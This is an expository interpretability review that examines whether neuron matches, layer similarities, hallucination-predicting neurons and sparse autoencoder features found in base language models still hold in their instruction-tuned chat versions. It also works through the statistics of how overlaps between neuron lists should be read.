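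There is some evidence that differences in generation matter more than differences in size, even among base models. Jalouzot and colleagues found that release date best predicted how similar a model is to others, followed by model family. Parameter count, number of training tokens and depth contributed less, and the broad type of architecture contributed little. In one comparison, a middle layer of Pythia-6.9B closely resembled a layer of Mamba-790M, which is far smaller and isn't a transformer. The Pythia layer was much less similar to a layer of Qwen3-4B, although Qwen3-4B is closer to Pythia-6.9B in size and architecture.

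Jalouzot and colleagues used release date as a stand-in for details they couldn't easily find, such as the types of training data and the amount of computation. Release date also reflects architecture changes that tend to arrive together, so we can't attribute the whole effect to training recipes. Their measure also describes whole layers on synthetic sentences with relative clauses, not single neurons on web text. Still, the result supports the general concern that if unrecorded differences already matter this much among base models, including post-trained models would add a second set and make the effect of size harder to isolate.

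### An exception among vision models

Dravid and colleagues report that the number of neurons that match between DINOv2, a family of image models, and image generators grows with model size, much as in the other vision families. In the successor family, DINOv3, the training recipe changed, and the count no longer rises steadily with size or follows a clear scaling law.

DINOv3's training builds on DINOv2's but adds constraints that push the network's intermediate representations to match statistics from earlier in training. The researchers suspect that these constraints change how features are organized across neurons. They didn't train the same model with and without the constraints, so another difference between the two families could be responsible.

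The DINOv3 exception shows that a model family can lose the trend after its developers change how they train it, but this is at most an analogy for post-training and isn't evidence about RLHF. DINOv3's training used no human preference judgments or chat data, and its constraints act directly on internal representations. The penalties that keep a chat model close to its starting point usually act on its output probabilities, so they restrict individual neurons only indirectly.

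The other vision families are another reason not to read too much into it. Their training objectives include matching images to captions, filling in hidden parts of an image, and generating images from noise. These objectives differ from one another at least as much as instruction tuning differs from pretraining. The exponents still fall between about 0.5 and 0.7, so a different objective is evidently not enough to destroy the trend.

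### Which text should both models read?

Dravid and colleagues matched base models on The Pile, which resembles the text those models were trained on. Some features that a chat model learns in post-training may activate only inside a chat template. For example, the activation of a neuron that responds to the start of an assistant's turn would hardly vary on web pages, so we could learn almost nothing about that role from its correlations.

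Using web text to compare chat models could bias the comparison in either direction. If web text doesn't trigger the new behavior, two chat models could look nearly as similar as their base models did, and the study would miss most of what changed. If post-training has altered how a model processes all text, the change would show up on web pages, but perhaps not where it matters most.

Chat templates also complicate the matching, because two chat models generally use different markers. The matching procedure works only on shared text, so it would have to discard the markers and compare the words between them. Even then, those words would follow different tokens in each model.

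Researchers who compare base and chat versions of a model have also had to change their prompts. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines how chat models come to agree with a user's stated opinion. Its main prompts contain a sentence like "I believe the answer is" followed by an option. This wording relies on the convention that "I" is the user and "you" is the model, which models learn in post-training. For the base model, the researchers had to state the opinion without pronouns. They then gave the chat model the same wording inside its template to keep at least the phrasing constant.

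How much the choice of text affects neuron matching is an open question, but a study of vision models gives a rough idea. Dravid and colleagues matched two models on real photographs and again on generated images. With 25,000 to 50,000 images, the generated set yielded about 93 percent as many matches. The overlap between the two sets of matches (the number in both divided by the number in either) was roughly 0.8, so about 86 of every 100 matches from real photographs also appeared with generated images. They call the effect modest. The effect of adding a chat template may be larger, because generated images are meant to look like photographs, while a chat template isn't meant to look like a web page.

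Wu and Khosla found larger effects in language models when they measured whole-layer similarity by correlating the distances between sentences in one model with those in another. The score was 0.47 when both models received the same sentences, 0.44 when one received paraphrases instead, and 0.22 when one received the words in scrambled order. In a separate test, both models received identical input. Natural sentences gave the highest similarity, replacing a single word in each sentence with an invented one gave about 0.48, and lists of invented words gave 0.31.

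Agreement changes little when the wording changes slightly, but it drops sharply when the text is no longer ordinary language. A chat template probably falls between those cases, since it adds a few odd tokens around normal sentences. But in a chat model, those tokens signal what kind of text should come next, so they may have more influence than so few tokens usually would.

### Shared weights and missing versions

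A Rosetta Neuron has to recur in an independently trained model. A chat model starts with its base model's weights, so the two aren't independent. Neuron 500 in the chat model began as neuron 500 in the base model, and any resemblance between them could be inherited.

Including both versions of a model would especially weaken the stricter counts, which require a neuron to match in two other families. If the two other models were Qwen2.5-7B and its chat version, the second match would add little evidence.

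This is a reason not to count a base model and its chat version as two separate models. It doesn't rule out comparing chat models from different families, since those don't share weights. But they might still agree because they learned to imitate the same source, if their developers trained them on answers from the same stronger chat model. Base models can have a similar problem. Jalouzot and colleagues describe Llama-3.2 and Ministral 3 as distilled families, so even their base models learned partly from other networks.

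Including post-trained models is also harder in practice, because a scaling curve needs a chat version at every size, and Dravid and colleagues used models from about 125 million to 32 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 has official chat versions, and Meta released instruction-tuned OPT models as OPT-IML. GPT-2 predates modern instruction tuning. Pythia is a suite of research models, and *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* includes only its base versions, while using both base and post-trained versions of the other four families.

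Pythia matters most here because it appears in 16 of the 21 model combinations behind the language results. Without it, only the five pairs of OPT and Qwen2.5 models remain. A researcher could instruction-tune every size of Pythia with one recipe, which would also solve the problem of undisclosed recipes, but that would be a separate project. The simplest reason may well have been that a study that needs these families has to use base models for most of its comparisons anyway.

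### Are released base models free of instruction data?

One objection to using only base models is that, even without post-training, they may have been trained on instructions and answers. Olmo 3's pretraining text included these by design. Text from chat models can also get into pretraining data by accident, since people publish so much of it on the web.

Researchers in other fields have run into the same difficulty. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) needed a model that predated training on other models' output, and treated davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, as a relatively clean example. For more recent base models such as Llama and Mistral, such training "cannot be excluded". Outsiders can't tell whether it happened, and the paper doesn't claim that it did.

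Of the four language model families in the matching study, the concern applies most to Qwen2.5. GPT-2 was released in 2019 and OPT in early 2022, and Pythia was trained on The Pile, which dates from 2020. ChatGPT became public in late 2022, so the training data for these three families can have contained little text from modern chatbots. Qwen2.5 was released in 2024, so its training data could more plausibly include instruction data or chatbot text.

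If Qwen2.5's pretraining did include instruction data, it didn't visibly break the pattern. Comparisons involving Qwen2.5 have exponents in the same range as the rest, and its matched neurons shift toward code and mathematics as the models grow, as Pythia's do. But if instruction data removed the same fraction of matches at every size, the exponent would stay the same and only the constant in the power law would fall. That constant already varies between families, so the drop wouldn't stand out.

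Instruction text in pretraining also differs from instruction tuning because it is a small part of a vast dataset, and the network learns to predict the user's question as well as the response. Restricting a study to base models reliably excludes preference training and reinforcement learning, but not instruction text. If a chat model wrote that text, the base model may pick up some effects of the chat model's preference training.

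"Pretrained only" is a nearly well-defined category for older model families, but for recent ones it describes which training stages are missing more than what data the model was trained on.

### Do results on base models carry over?

The other objection is that people mostly use chat models, and a result about base models may not apply to them. Dravid and colleagues suggest that Rosetta Neurons could help researchers discover interpretable units. Anyone using such a neuron to monitor a deployed chat model would need to know that the neuron still responds to the same thing after post-training.

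*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* compared a base model and its chat version on the same task. The base model already had the mechanism for agreeing with the user, but post-training changed the mechanism's parts by different amounts. The study measured the effect of individual attention heads, the units within an attention layer that bring in information from other positions. The heads that retrieve the answer to the question were essentially unchanged. The early heads that carry the stated opinion became stronger, with a slope of 1.33 when their effects in the chat model were plotted against those in the base model.

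For the ten strongest early heads, the average effect was 0.116 in the chat model and 0.051 in the base model. That comparison probably exaggerates the change, because the researchers chose the heads for their strength in the chat model, and such heads tend to look weaker in any other model. The slope is more reliable because it covers all the early heads. The result is limited to one behavior and to attention heads rather than MLP neurons, but it suggests that post-training can leave components in place and still change how much they contribute.

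*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) compares the base and chat versions of Qwen3 on two tasks, at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The first task is to choose between "a" and "an" to fit a word the model hasn't yet produced. The base models did slightly better on this task, with consistently higher recall of "an" from 1.7 billion parameters upward. The second is to choose between "is" and "are", which involves some arithmetic. The chat models did much better on this one. Both versions recalled "are" well, but only the chat models eventually learned to recall "is".

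The explanation given there is that the first task resembles pretraining text, while the second involves mathematics, which instruction tuning emphasizes. That fits the idea that post-training improves some abilities while slightly weakening others. But these results measure performance, and two models with much the same neurons can perform differently, for instance if their later layers use the same activations in different ways.

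Neither study shows whether the number of Rosetta Neurons would follow the same power law in chat models. A fairly small experiment could begin to answer this. The five pairs of OPT and Qwen2.5 models run from about 1.3 billion to 30 billion parameters. A researcher could keep the same OPT models and text, replace each Qwen2.5 base model with its chat version, and run the matching again. Since post-training would be the only change, any difference in the matches would be due to it. The researcher could also check whether the matched neurons in each chat model have the same indices as those in its base model, because the number of matches could stay the same even if different neurons matched.

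## How much do a model's neurons and layers change when it is instruction-tuned?

A chat model starts from its base model's weights, so each of its neurons has a counterpart at the same position in the base model. Post-training adjusts the weights in small steps, so two neurons are unlikely to swap places. Researchers can therefore compare neurons index by index instead of searching for the best match. Both models also usually split text into the same tokens, so their activations can be compared token by token without averaging.

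A neuron with the same index in a base model and its chat version doesn't necessarily have the same role in both. Post-training could in principle turn a neuron that responds to dogs into one that responds to apologies. Published scores for agreement between base and chat models range from above 0.9 to below 0.4, sometimes within a single study. The scores measure different things, and some of the low ones may have little to do with post-training.

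Most of the chat models in these comparisons had preference training as well as instruction tuning, so the results reflect the combined effect and can't be used to separate instruction tuning from reward optimization.

### Do layers still group texts in the same way?

We can compare whole layers without pairing neurons. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, did this for 24 openly released models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They took 2,048 web texts, mostly news articles, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each text after every layer. For each text, they listed the ten other texts with the most similar vectors.

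Two layers agree on a text to the extent that their lists overlap. If N_f(x) is the set of ten nearest neighbors of text x according to layer f, the similarity of layers f and g is

similarity(f, g) = average over all texts x of |N_f(x) ∩ N_g(x)| / 10

This measure is called mutual k-nearest neighbors, here with k = 10. It equals 1 if the lists are always identical and averages about 0.005 (10/2,047) if they are unrelated.

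Wolfram and Schein found across their comparisons that a layer tends to resemble layers at a similar relative depth in other models more than it resembles distant layers of its own model. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B share seven of their ten nearest neighbors, although different companies trained the two models. Layer 30 of the Llama model gives ten different neighbors, six of which also appear on the list from layer 40 of Gemma-2-9B.

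Eight of the 24 models are instruction-tuned. For every pair of models, layers at corresponding depths were more similar on average than other layers, and the difference was statistically significant. So this pattern holds on web text even when instruction-tuned models are included. This is a weak test, though, because post-training could make two models considerably less similar without removing the pattern.

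In an appendix, Wolfram and Schein compare Gemma-2-9B with its instruct version. On web text, the two models are similar at corresponding depths throughout the network. On prompts from IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether models follow instructions, similarity is much lower in the later layers. The appendix presents these results as heat maps without numerical values, so it shows where the models differ but not by how much. The comparison covers only this pair of models.

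Wolfram and Schein suggest that later layers may perform the functions that instruction tuning targets, while early layers do work that both models need, such as parsing the input. They also suggest that Gemma's developers may have trained only the later layers. Another possible explanation is that the measure uses the last token of each prompt. After a news article, both models predict a continuation of the article. After an instruction, the chat model predicts the start of a response, while the base model may predict another sentence of the prompt. Late layers are closest to the prediction, so they should differ most when the two models' predictions differ.

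The result supports the earlier concern that matching neurons on web text could miss much of what post-training changes. Dravid and colleagues used the Pile, which is largely the kind of text on which Gemma's two versions look alike.

The support is only indirect, because nearest neighbors don't measure changes in single neurons. Rotating all of a layer's vectors in the same way would preserve the distances between texts, and therefore the neighbor lists, but turn every coordinate into a mixture of the old ones. Conversely, post-training could change the neighbor lists by amplifying a few coordinates and leaving most of them the same.

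Layers can also agree because of superficial properties of the text. Many of the neighbors that the two models shared for the ice climbing text end with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. When Wolfram and Schein used strings of random characters instead, early and late layers tended to group the strings by their last few characters. Post-training probably changes little about how a model represents properties like these, so two models could look very similar on web text even if features that matter more for a conversation have changed.

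### Do a neuron's weights still point to the same word?

Another way to compare models is to look at the weights themselves, which avoids the choice of text altogether. This requires one more detail about the MLP. In Llama models and many other recent ones, each neuron has two rows of input weights, and its activation is the product

m = φ(W_gate h) × (W_up h)

where h is the vector that enters the MLP. The second matrix, W_up, is called the up-projection. A neuron's row in it specifies a direction to look for in the residual stream.

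Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, translated these directions into words. He treated each neuron's up-projection row as a vector in the residual stream and passed it through the final layer, which turns such vectors into token probabilities. The token with the highest probability is the one most associated with that neuron. For instance, neuron 1,442 in layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B points to "dog", and also to "puppy" and words for dog in other languages.

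Davies did this for all 458,752 MLP neurons in the base model and in its instruct version. The top token was the same for 75.4 percent of neurons and different for the other 113,000 or so. Since the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, a neuron with an entirely new direction would rarely keep its top token by chance.

The "dog" neuron kept both its top token and its effect on the output after instruction tuning. Davies gave the base model the phrase "My favourite animal is" and set the neuron to a range of values. Strongly negative values reduced the probability of "dog" to zero, and strongly positive ones raised it above 0.9. When he fixed the neuron at a high value in the instruct model and asked about its favorite animal, its answers were always about dogs. Without the intervention, its answers also included elephants, cats and sloths.

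The 75.4 percent figure could understate or overstate how much survives instruction tuning. It could understate it because many neurons have no strong association with any token. If a neuron's top two tokens have probabilities of 1.01 and 1.00 percent, a tiny change in its weights can reverse their order, and the neuron then counts as changed. The figure could overstate survival because a neuron can keep its top token while much of the rest of its row changes.

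The method also leaves out the gate row and the output weights, but the up-projection row alone doesn't determine whether a neuron promotes or suppresses the token it points to. For example, one neuron in the last layer points to "California" in its up-projection, but Davies had to force it to a strongly negative value to make the model predict that word. Two models could therefore share an up-projection row and use it differently.

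### Do the same neurons respond to instructions?

Comparisons on web text may miss what post-training changes, and weights don't show when a neuron is active. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, instead recorded activations on instructions. They assembled 1,200 instructions in six categories, such as coding, math and summarization. Each category had 100 instructions written by an AI model and 100 from existing datasets.

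For each instruction, they calculated the fraction of tokens at which each neuron's activation was above zero, then selected the neurons with the highest fractions across the whole model and called them instruction-specific neurons. They did this in both the base model and its chat version, which gives two sets of neurons for each instruction. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. The table shows the average similarity for the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring categories in each pair of models.

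| Base model and its chat version | Lowest category | Highest category |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.44 | 0.59 |

Jaccard similarity is easy to misread because it is lower than the share of neurons that stay in the set. If two sets of the same size have a Jaccard similarity of 0.5, two thirds of the neurons in each set are also in the other. A value of 0.38 means that 55 percent stay, and 0.62 means that 77 percent do.

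The measure also falls if the second set is larger. If a base model has 100 selected neurons and its chat version has the same 100 plus 50 more, the similarity is 0.67, even though the chat version kept all 100. This may have affected the results, since Zhang and colleagues report that the chat models had more instruction-specific neurons. In two Llama-2-7B examples, one coding instruction and one math instruction, they found the increase mainly in the early and late layers.

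Ranking neurons by how often their activations are above zero can exaggerate small changes. Suppose a neuron's activations on four tokens are 2.00, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. It is above zero on all four, so it ranks at the top. If post-training lowers every activation by 0.02, the neuron is above zero on only one token and no longer ranks near the top. The correlation between its old and new activations is 1, so the method that Dravid and colleagues used would measure no change. Short instructions make this worse because, with ten or so tokens, the fraction of activations above zero can take only a few values.

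Zhang and colleagues also compared the base and chat versions of Qwen1.5-MoE on the same instructions. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has sixty small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses four of them for each token. The researchers calculated how often each expert in each layer was chosen and correlated these frequencies between the two versions. The average Pearson correlation was between 0.91 and 0.94, depending on the category.

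They conclude that the model relies on its experts in much the same way after post-training, and that neurons inside the experts may account for more of the change. That could be true, but the two results also use different measures. The expert result is a correlation over all experts, while the neuron result is the overlap between two lists of top scorers. When Zhang and colleagues listed the five most active expert numbers for each category, 25 of the 30 entries stayed the same. That is a Jaccard overlap of 0.71 over all six lists, noticeably lower than the correlations.

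### Do neurons that signal hallucination already do so in the base model?

The most direct way to test whether a neuron had its role before post-training is to find the role in a chat model, then look for it in the base model. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for hallucinations, answers that sound plausible but are false.

Researchers asked six chat models each trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it always answered correctly and 1,000 it always answered incorrectly. They then measured each MLP neuron's contribution while the model produced the answer, defined as the length of the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream divided by the length of the vector the whole MLP adds.

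Gao and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict false answers from a weighted sum of these contributions, with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero so that only a few neurons remain. They call the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. These made up less than 0.1 percent of each model's neurons, and Gemma-3-4B had about 35. On new trivia questions, the classifiers were right 70 to 84 percent of the time, compared with 56 to 68 percent for classifiers built on the same number of random neurons.

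The researchers applied the same classifiers to the base models without retraining them. They added "Answer:" on a new line after each question and stopped the output at the next line break, so that the base models would give short answers too.

They also switched from accuracy to AUROC because post-training can shift all activations up or down. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose the chat model's false answers score 0.8 and 0.6, its correct ones 0.4 and 0.2, and the classifier flags anything above 0.5. If every score is 0.4 higher in the base model, the classifier flags all four answers, but the AUROC is still 1 because the false answers still rank above the correct ones.

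In all six base models, the AUROC was above chance on each of three question sets. It exceeded 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA, the source of the training questions. For comparison, *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports an average of 0.783 for classifiers of this kind when the training and test questions come from the same domain. A score of 0.86 on a model that wasn't used in training is clear evidence that the classifier relies on something the two models share.

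Scores only slightly above 0.5 would be much weaker evidence, because even random neurons gave better than chance accuracy in the chat models. Some information about false answers is therefore available almost anywhere in the network. Applying the random-neuron classifiers to the base models too would have been useful. The AUROC also describes the weighted sum, so a few neurons could carry the signal while others no longer do.

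Gao and colleagues then checked how much post-training had changed the H-neurons' weights. They ranked all neurons by how much the direction of their input and output weights changed, from 0 (largest change) to 1 (smallest). An average rank of 0.5 would be typical, and the H-neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral-Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models. This supports the view that post-training changed these neurons little, although 0.58 is only slightly above typical and a rank doesn't measure the absolute size of a change.

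### How stable is a list of neurons within one model?

Before we attribute a low overlap between lists of neurons to post-training, we need to know how much a list changes when the model stays the same. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) reports this for H-neurons. It repeats the detection experiment in Gemma 3 4B and a related medical model, MedGemma 4B, and again finds small sets of neurons that predict false answers. In Gemma, the AUROC was 0.81 on TriviaQA and 0.97 on biomedical questions, but only 0.63 on a third set.

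They then selected neurons again in the same model, using training data resampled at random with replacement. The average Jaccard similarity between the resulting sets was 0.47 for TriviaQA, 0.69 for the biomedical questions and 0.45 for the third set. A resample leaves out roughly a third of the original examples, so this is a fairly demanding test, but it shows how easily the selection changes.

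The lists change because many neurons are interchangeable for this purpose. Of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected in Gemma, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. If two neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to leave only one in the classifier, and which one remains depends on small differences in the data. Two lists could then have no neurons in common even if both neurons behave exactly as before. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, similarly found that the hallucination signal in four models was distributed and redundant when the models answered medical questions.

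Changing the questions also had a large effect. In Gemma, the TriviaQA and biomedical lists shared four neurons, a Jaccard similarity of 0.29. When Cavus and colleagues compared Gemma's TriviaQA list with MedGemma's biomedical list, they found three shared neurons and a similarity of 0.23. Here, changing both the model and the questions left only one fewer shared neuron than changing the questions alone. The lists have at most ten neurons each, too few to tell how much changing the model matters in general.

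These numbers fall in much the same range as the base-to-chat similarities of 0.38 to 0.62, but they aren't an exact baseline for instruction-specific neurons, which Zhang and colleagues selected by a different method. Unless the selection is repeated within each model, we can't tell how much of the gap between the base-to-chat similarities and 1 is due to post-training.

### Very large activations mostly persist

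One of the earlier observations about chat models came from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which found that a few coordinates of the residual stream (not MLP neurons) take very large values at certain tokens. In Llama-2-7B, the largest value in a middle layer was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. The paper counted a value as massive if it was above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median.

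In this model, massive activations occur in coordinates 1,415 and 2,533, at the first token of the text and at the first period or line break. They hardly vary with the text, so they act as built-in constants, and the model depends on them. Setting four of them to zero reduced average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69 to 37 percent, but setting them to their usual values made almost no difference.

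Sun and colleagues found that massive activations keep largely the same values and positions after instruction tuning in the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. The exception was Mixtral-8x7B, whose base model also has massive activations at line breaks, while its instruct version does not. Sun and colleagues left the reason for future work.

A constant that persists through post-training is weak evidence that features persist, since it doesn't depend on the text. Large constants can also distort other comparisons. Suppose two vectors of 4,096 coordinates both have values of 2,600 and −1,500 in the same two places, and values of about 0.5 in magnitude everywhere else. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, is 0.9999 even if the other 4,094 values are unrelated. A researcher who averaged such similarities over tokens could conclude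 that post-training changed almost nothing, even though the high average came from the two large constants.

### Why a correlation of 0.9 can mean an overlap of 44 percent

The smallest overlaps come from studies that select a few neurons for a specific task. For example, *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compared 200 selected neurons in each of two base models with 200 in its chat version. For both recalling capital cities and subject-verb agreement, 12 to 29 percent of the selected neurons were the same in the base and chat versions.

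Low overlaps like this are compatible with high correlations because a list of top scorers depends only on the extreme end of the ranking. For example, suppose every neuron has one score for some task in the base model and another in the chat version. The two scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, meaning that each has a bell curve and they are related linearly, with random scatter. Their correlation is 0.9, and we select the top 0.1 percent of neurons in each model.

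A score in the top 0.1 percent is more than 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. A neuron that scores exactly 3.09 in the base model has an expected score of 0.9 × 3.09 = 2.78 in the chat version, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44. Its chance of being in the chat version's top 0.1 percent is 24 percent. Neurons with higher base scores have a better chance, and the average across the base model's top 0.1 percent is 44 percent.

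In a model with 458,752 neurons, each list has about 459, and about 202 are on both. Two unrelated rankings would share 0.1 percent of each list, which is less than one neuron on average. The same correlation gives very different overlaps at other cutoffs:

| Neurons selected in each model | Share in both lists | Share expected by chance | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 86% | 50% | 0.75 |
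| Top 10% | 69% | 10% | 0.53 |
| Top 1% | 54% | 1% | 0.37 |
| Top 0.1% | 44% | 0.1% | 0.28 |

If the top 0.1 percent of neurons before and after tuning overlap by 44 percent, more than half the list has changed, yet the overlap is 440 times what chance would give. An overlap is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the list and the chance level. Even if the neurons' scores before and after tuning had a correlation of 0.99, about a fifth of the top 0.1 percent would change. At a correlation of 0.7, 84 percent would.

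Most neurons that drop off the list don't fall far. In this model, 93 percent of the neurons in one version's top 0.1 percent are in the other version's top 1 percent. This could explain why the H-neuron classifiers worked on base models even though lists of such neurons are unstable. The classifiers could work as long as the chat model's neurons also carried the signal in the base model, even if a new search of the base model would select different neurons.

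The same reasoning may account for the two results on Qwen1.5-MoE. If the activation frequencies of its neurons also correlated at 0.9, and if the lists contained the top 10 percent, we'd expect a Jaccard similarity of 0.53, which is within the measured range of 0.44 to 0.59. Zhang and colleagues didn't report that correlation for neurons, so we can conclude only that the overlap could be this low even if neurons changed no more than experts.

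Real scores may not follow a bell curve. If a few neurons score far above all the others, they will stay on the list more reliably than the calculation predicts. If many neurons are nearly tied at the cutoff, the lists will overlap less. The calculation also doesn't distinguish changes caused by post-training from measurement noise. Scoring the same base model twice on different questions could also give a correlation of 0.9, and the overlap would again be 44 percent.

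None of these studies reports what would be the most informative measurement for neuron matching, the correlation between each neuron's activations in the base model and in the chat version on the same text. The layer comparison suggests that this correlation would be high for most neurons on web text and lower in the later layers on instructions, but neighbor lists can't confirm that for individual neurons. Measuring it would take much less computation than matching neurons between two unrelated models, because each neuron has only one candidate match.

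## Do features learned from a base model still describe its chat version?

Most neurons mix several features, so an unchanged neuron is weak evidence about which features remain after post-training. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) allow a more direct test. Researchers can train an SAE on a base model, apply it to the chat version, and measure how well the features it learned still describe the chat model's activations.

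Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, so researchers often reuse existing ones. For example, *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses an SAE trained on the base model to look for features of style and emotion in Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct. If SAEs didn't transfer from base models to their chat versions, the feature labels in such a study might be wrong.

### How an SAE rewrites an activation

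Let x be the residual stream vector at one token. An SAE has an encoder, which turns x into a list of latents f, and a decoder, which turns f back into an approximation of x:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f is much longer than x, and the function σ sets most of its entries to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the residual stream, and together these columns are the dictionary. The decoder adds up the directions in the amounts that f specifies, plus a fixed offset b_dec. In the classic version, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, write out before turning to newer ones, training minimizes

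loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the latents' activations, and it pushes the SAE to use few latents.

Suppose x has only two coordinates and the dictionary has three directions: JavaScript (1, 0), cities (0.6, 0.8) and dates (0, 1). The activation (2.6, 0.8) can be written as 2 units of JavaScript plus 1 of cities, or as 2.6 units of JavaScript plus 0.8 of dates. Both reconstruct it exactly, but the penalty is 3λ for the first and 3.4λ for the second, so training favors the first.

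This penalty also makes active latents slightly too weak, since shrinking them lowers the loss. Newer SAEs avoid the problem by controlling the number of active latents, called L0, instead of the sum of their values. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own threshold and sets the latent to zero when its value is below that threshold. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2*.

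### What the transfer test measures

The test uses two SAEs with the same settings, one trained on a layer of the base model and the other on the same layer of the chat model. Both reconstruct the chat model's activations. The chat model's SAE is the standard of comparison, because no SAE reconstructs activations perfectly, even those of the model it was trained on.

One measure is the share of variance that the reconstruction misses,

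unexplained variance = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² / mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. The other measure concerns the model's predictions. Researchers replace x with x̂ in the middle of the chat model's computation, let the remaining layers run, and record how much the next-token loss rises. A rise of 0.10 means that the probability of the correct token falls by about 10 percent, on a geometric average.

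The two measures can give different results. An error in a direction that later layers don't use adds to the unexplained variance but not to the loss. A small error in an important direction can raise the loss while adding little to the unexplained variance.

### The first results, from 2024

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, ran this test on three pairs of models: Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5 0.5B and the first-generation Gemma 2B, each with its chat version. They trained every SAE on the Pile, at one middle layer. For Mistral-7B, each SAE had about 131,000 latents and trained on 800 million tokens. These are the results for Mistral on other text from the Pile:

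| SAE trained on | Inserted into | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 68.1% | 0.12 |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 52.6% | 0.28 |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 69.2% | 0.08 |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 60.9% | 0.10 |

In the chat model, the base SAE raised the loss by only 0.02 more than the chat SAE did. By comparison, post-training alone had raised the model's loss on this text by 0.19.

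The base SAE did worse on the other measures, explaining 8 percentage points less of the variance than the chat SAE while using 25 percent more latents. Transfer also worked less well from chat to base than from base to chat, since inserting the chat SAE into the base model more than doubled the rise in loss.

Kissane and colleagues also report the percentage of loss recovered, which compares an SAE with setting the whole activation to zero. In the chat model, the base SAE scores 98.85 percent and the chat SAE scores 99.01 percent. This measure can hide differences between SAEs, because zeroing the activation raises the loss so much, from 1.70 to 10.37, that almost any reasonable SAE scores above 95 percent. Even the chat SAE in the base model scores 96.8 percent.

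The test failed in two cases. The first involves activations of extreme length, which occur mostly at the marker that opens a text and at line breaks. They make up about 0.2 percent of Mistral's activations, and the table leaves them out. Including them lowers the base SAE's explained variance in the chat model from 60.9 to 32.2 percent. These are probably the massive activations that Sun and colleagues found instruction tuning leaves largely unchanged, but a small relative change in a huge number can still be a large error. If a coordinate moves from 2,000 to 2,040, the squared error is 1,600.

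Kissane and colleagues fixed this problem by continuing to train the base SAE on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, less than 1 percent of the original amount. Explained variance rose to 65.4 percent with the extreme activations included, compared with 69.4 percent for the SAE trained from scratch.

The second failure was Gemma 2B, where the base SAE transferred poorly. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to the unusually large difference between the model's base and chat weights. A follow-up, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, found the same contrast between Mistral-7B and Gemma-2b and concluded that transfer depends on the model and on how its developers fine-tuned it.

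### The text matters more than the model

Because chat models are meant to respond to instructions, Kissane and colleagues also had Mistral's chat version respond to about 50 of them and tested both SAEs on the responses. The base SAE explained 49.7 percent of the variance and the chat SAE 54.4 percent, a difference of about 5 points. The chat SAE had explained 69.2 percent on the Pile, so changing the text lowered the variance it explained by about 15 points, roughly three times the difference between the two SAEs.

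In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in six newer pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained SAEs on base models reading web text. The variance the SAEs left unexplained rose by about 5 percent when the base model read chat conversations instead, and by another 2 to 3 percent when the chat model read those conversations. Roughly two thirds of the increase therefore came from the switch to chat text.

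The base SAEs did about 9 percent worse than SAEs trained on the chat model and chat data. The true gap may be larger, because the chat SAEs had only a quarter as much training data. Qwen2.5 was an exception, with almost no deterioration at any stage. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to conversations in Qwen's pretraining data, which fits the earlier suspicion that Qwen2.5's base models are less purely "base" than older ones.

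### Where in the network transfer fails

Kissane and colleagues tested one middle layer per model. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six layers of Dream-7B, from layer 1 to layer 27. Dream is a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills in the blanks over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Wang, Jiang and colleagues trained one set of SAEs on the base model and another on the instruction-tuned model, then inserted both sets into the instruction-tuned model.

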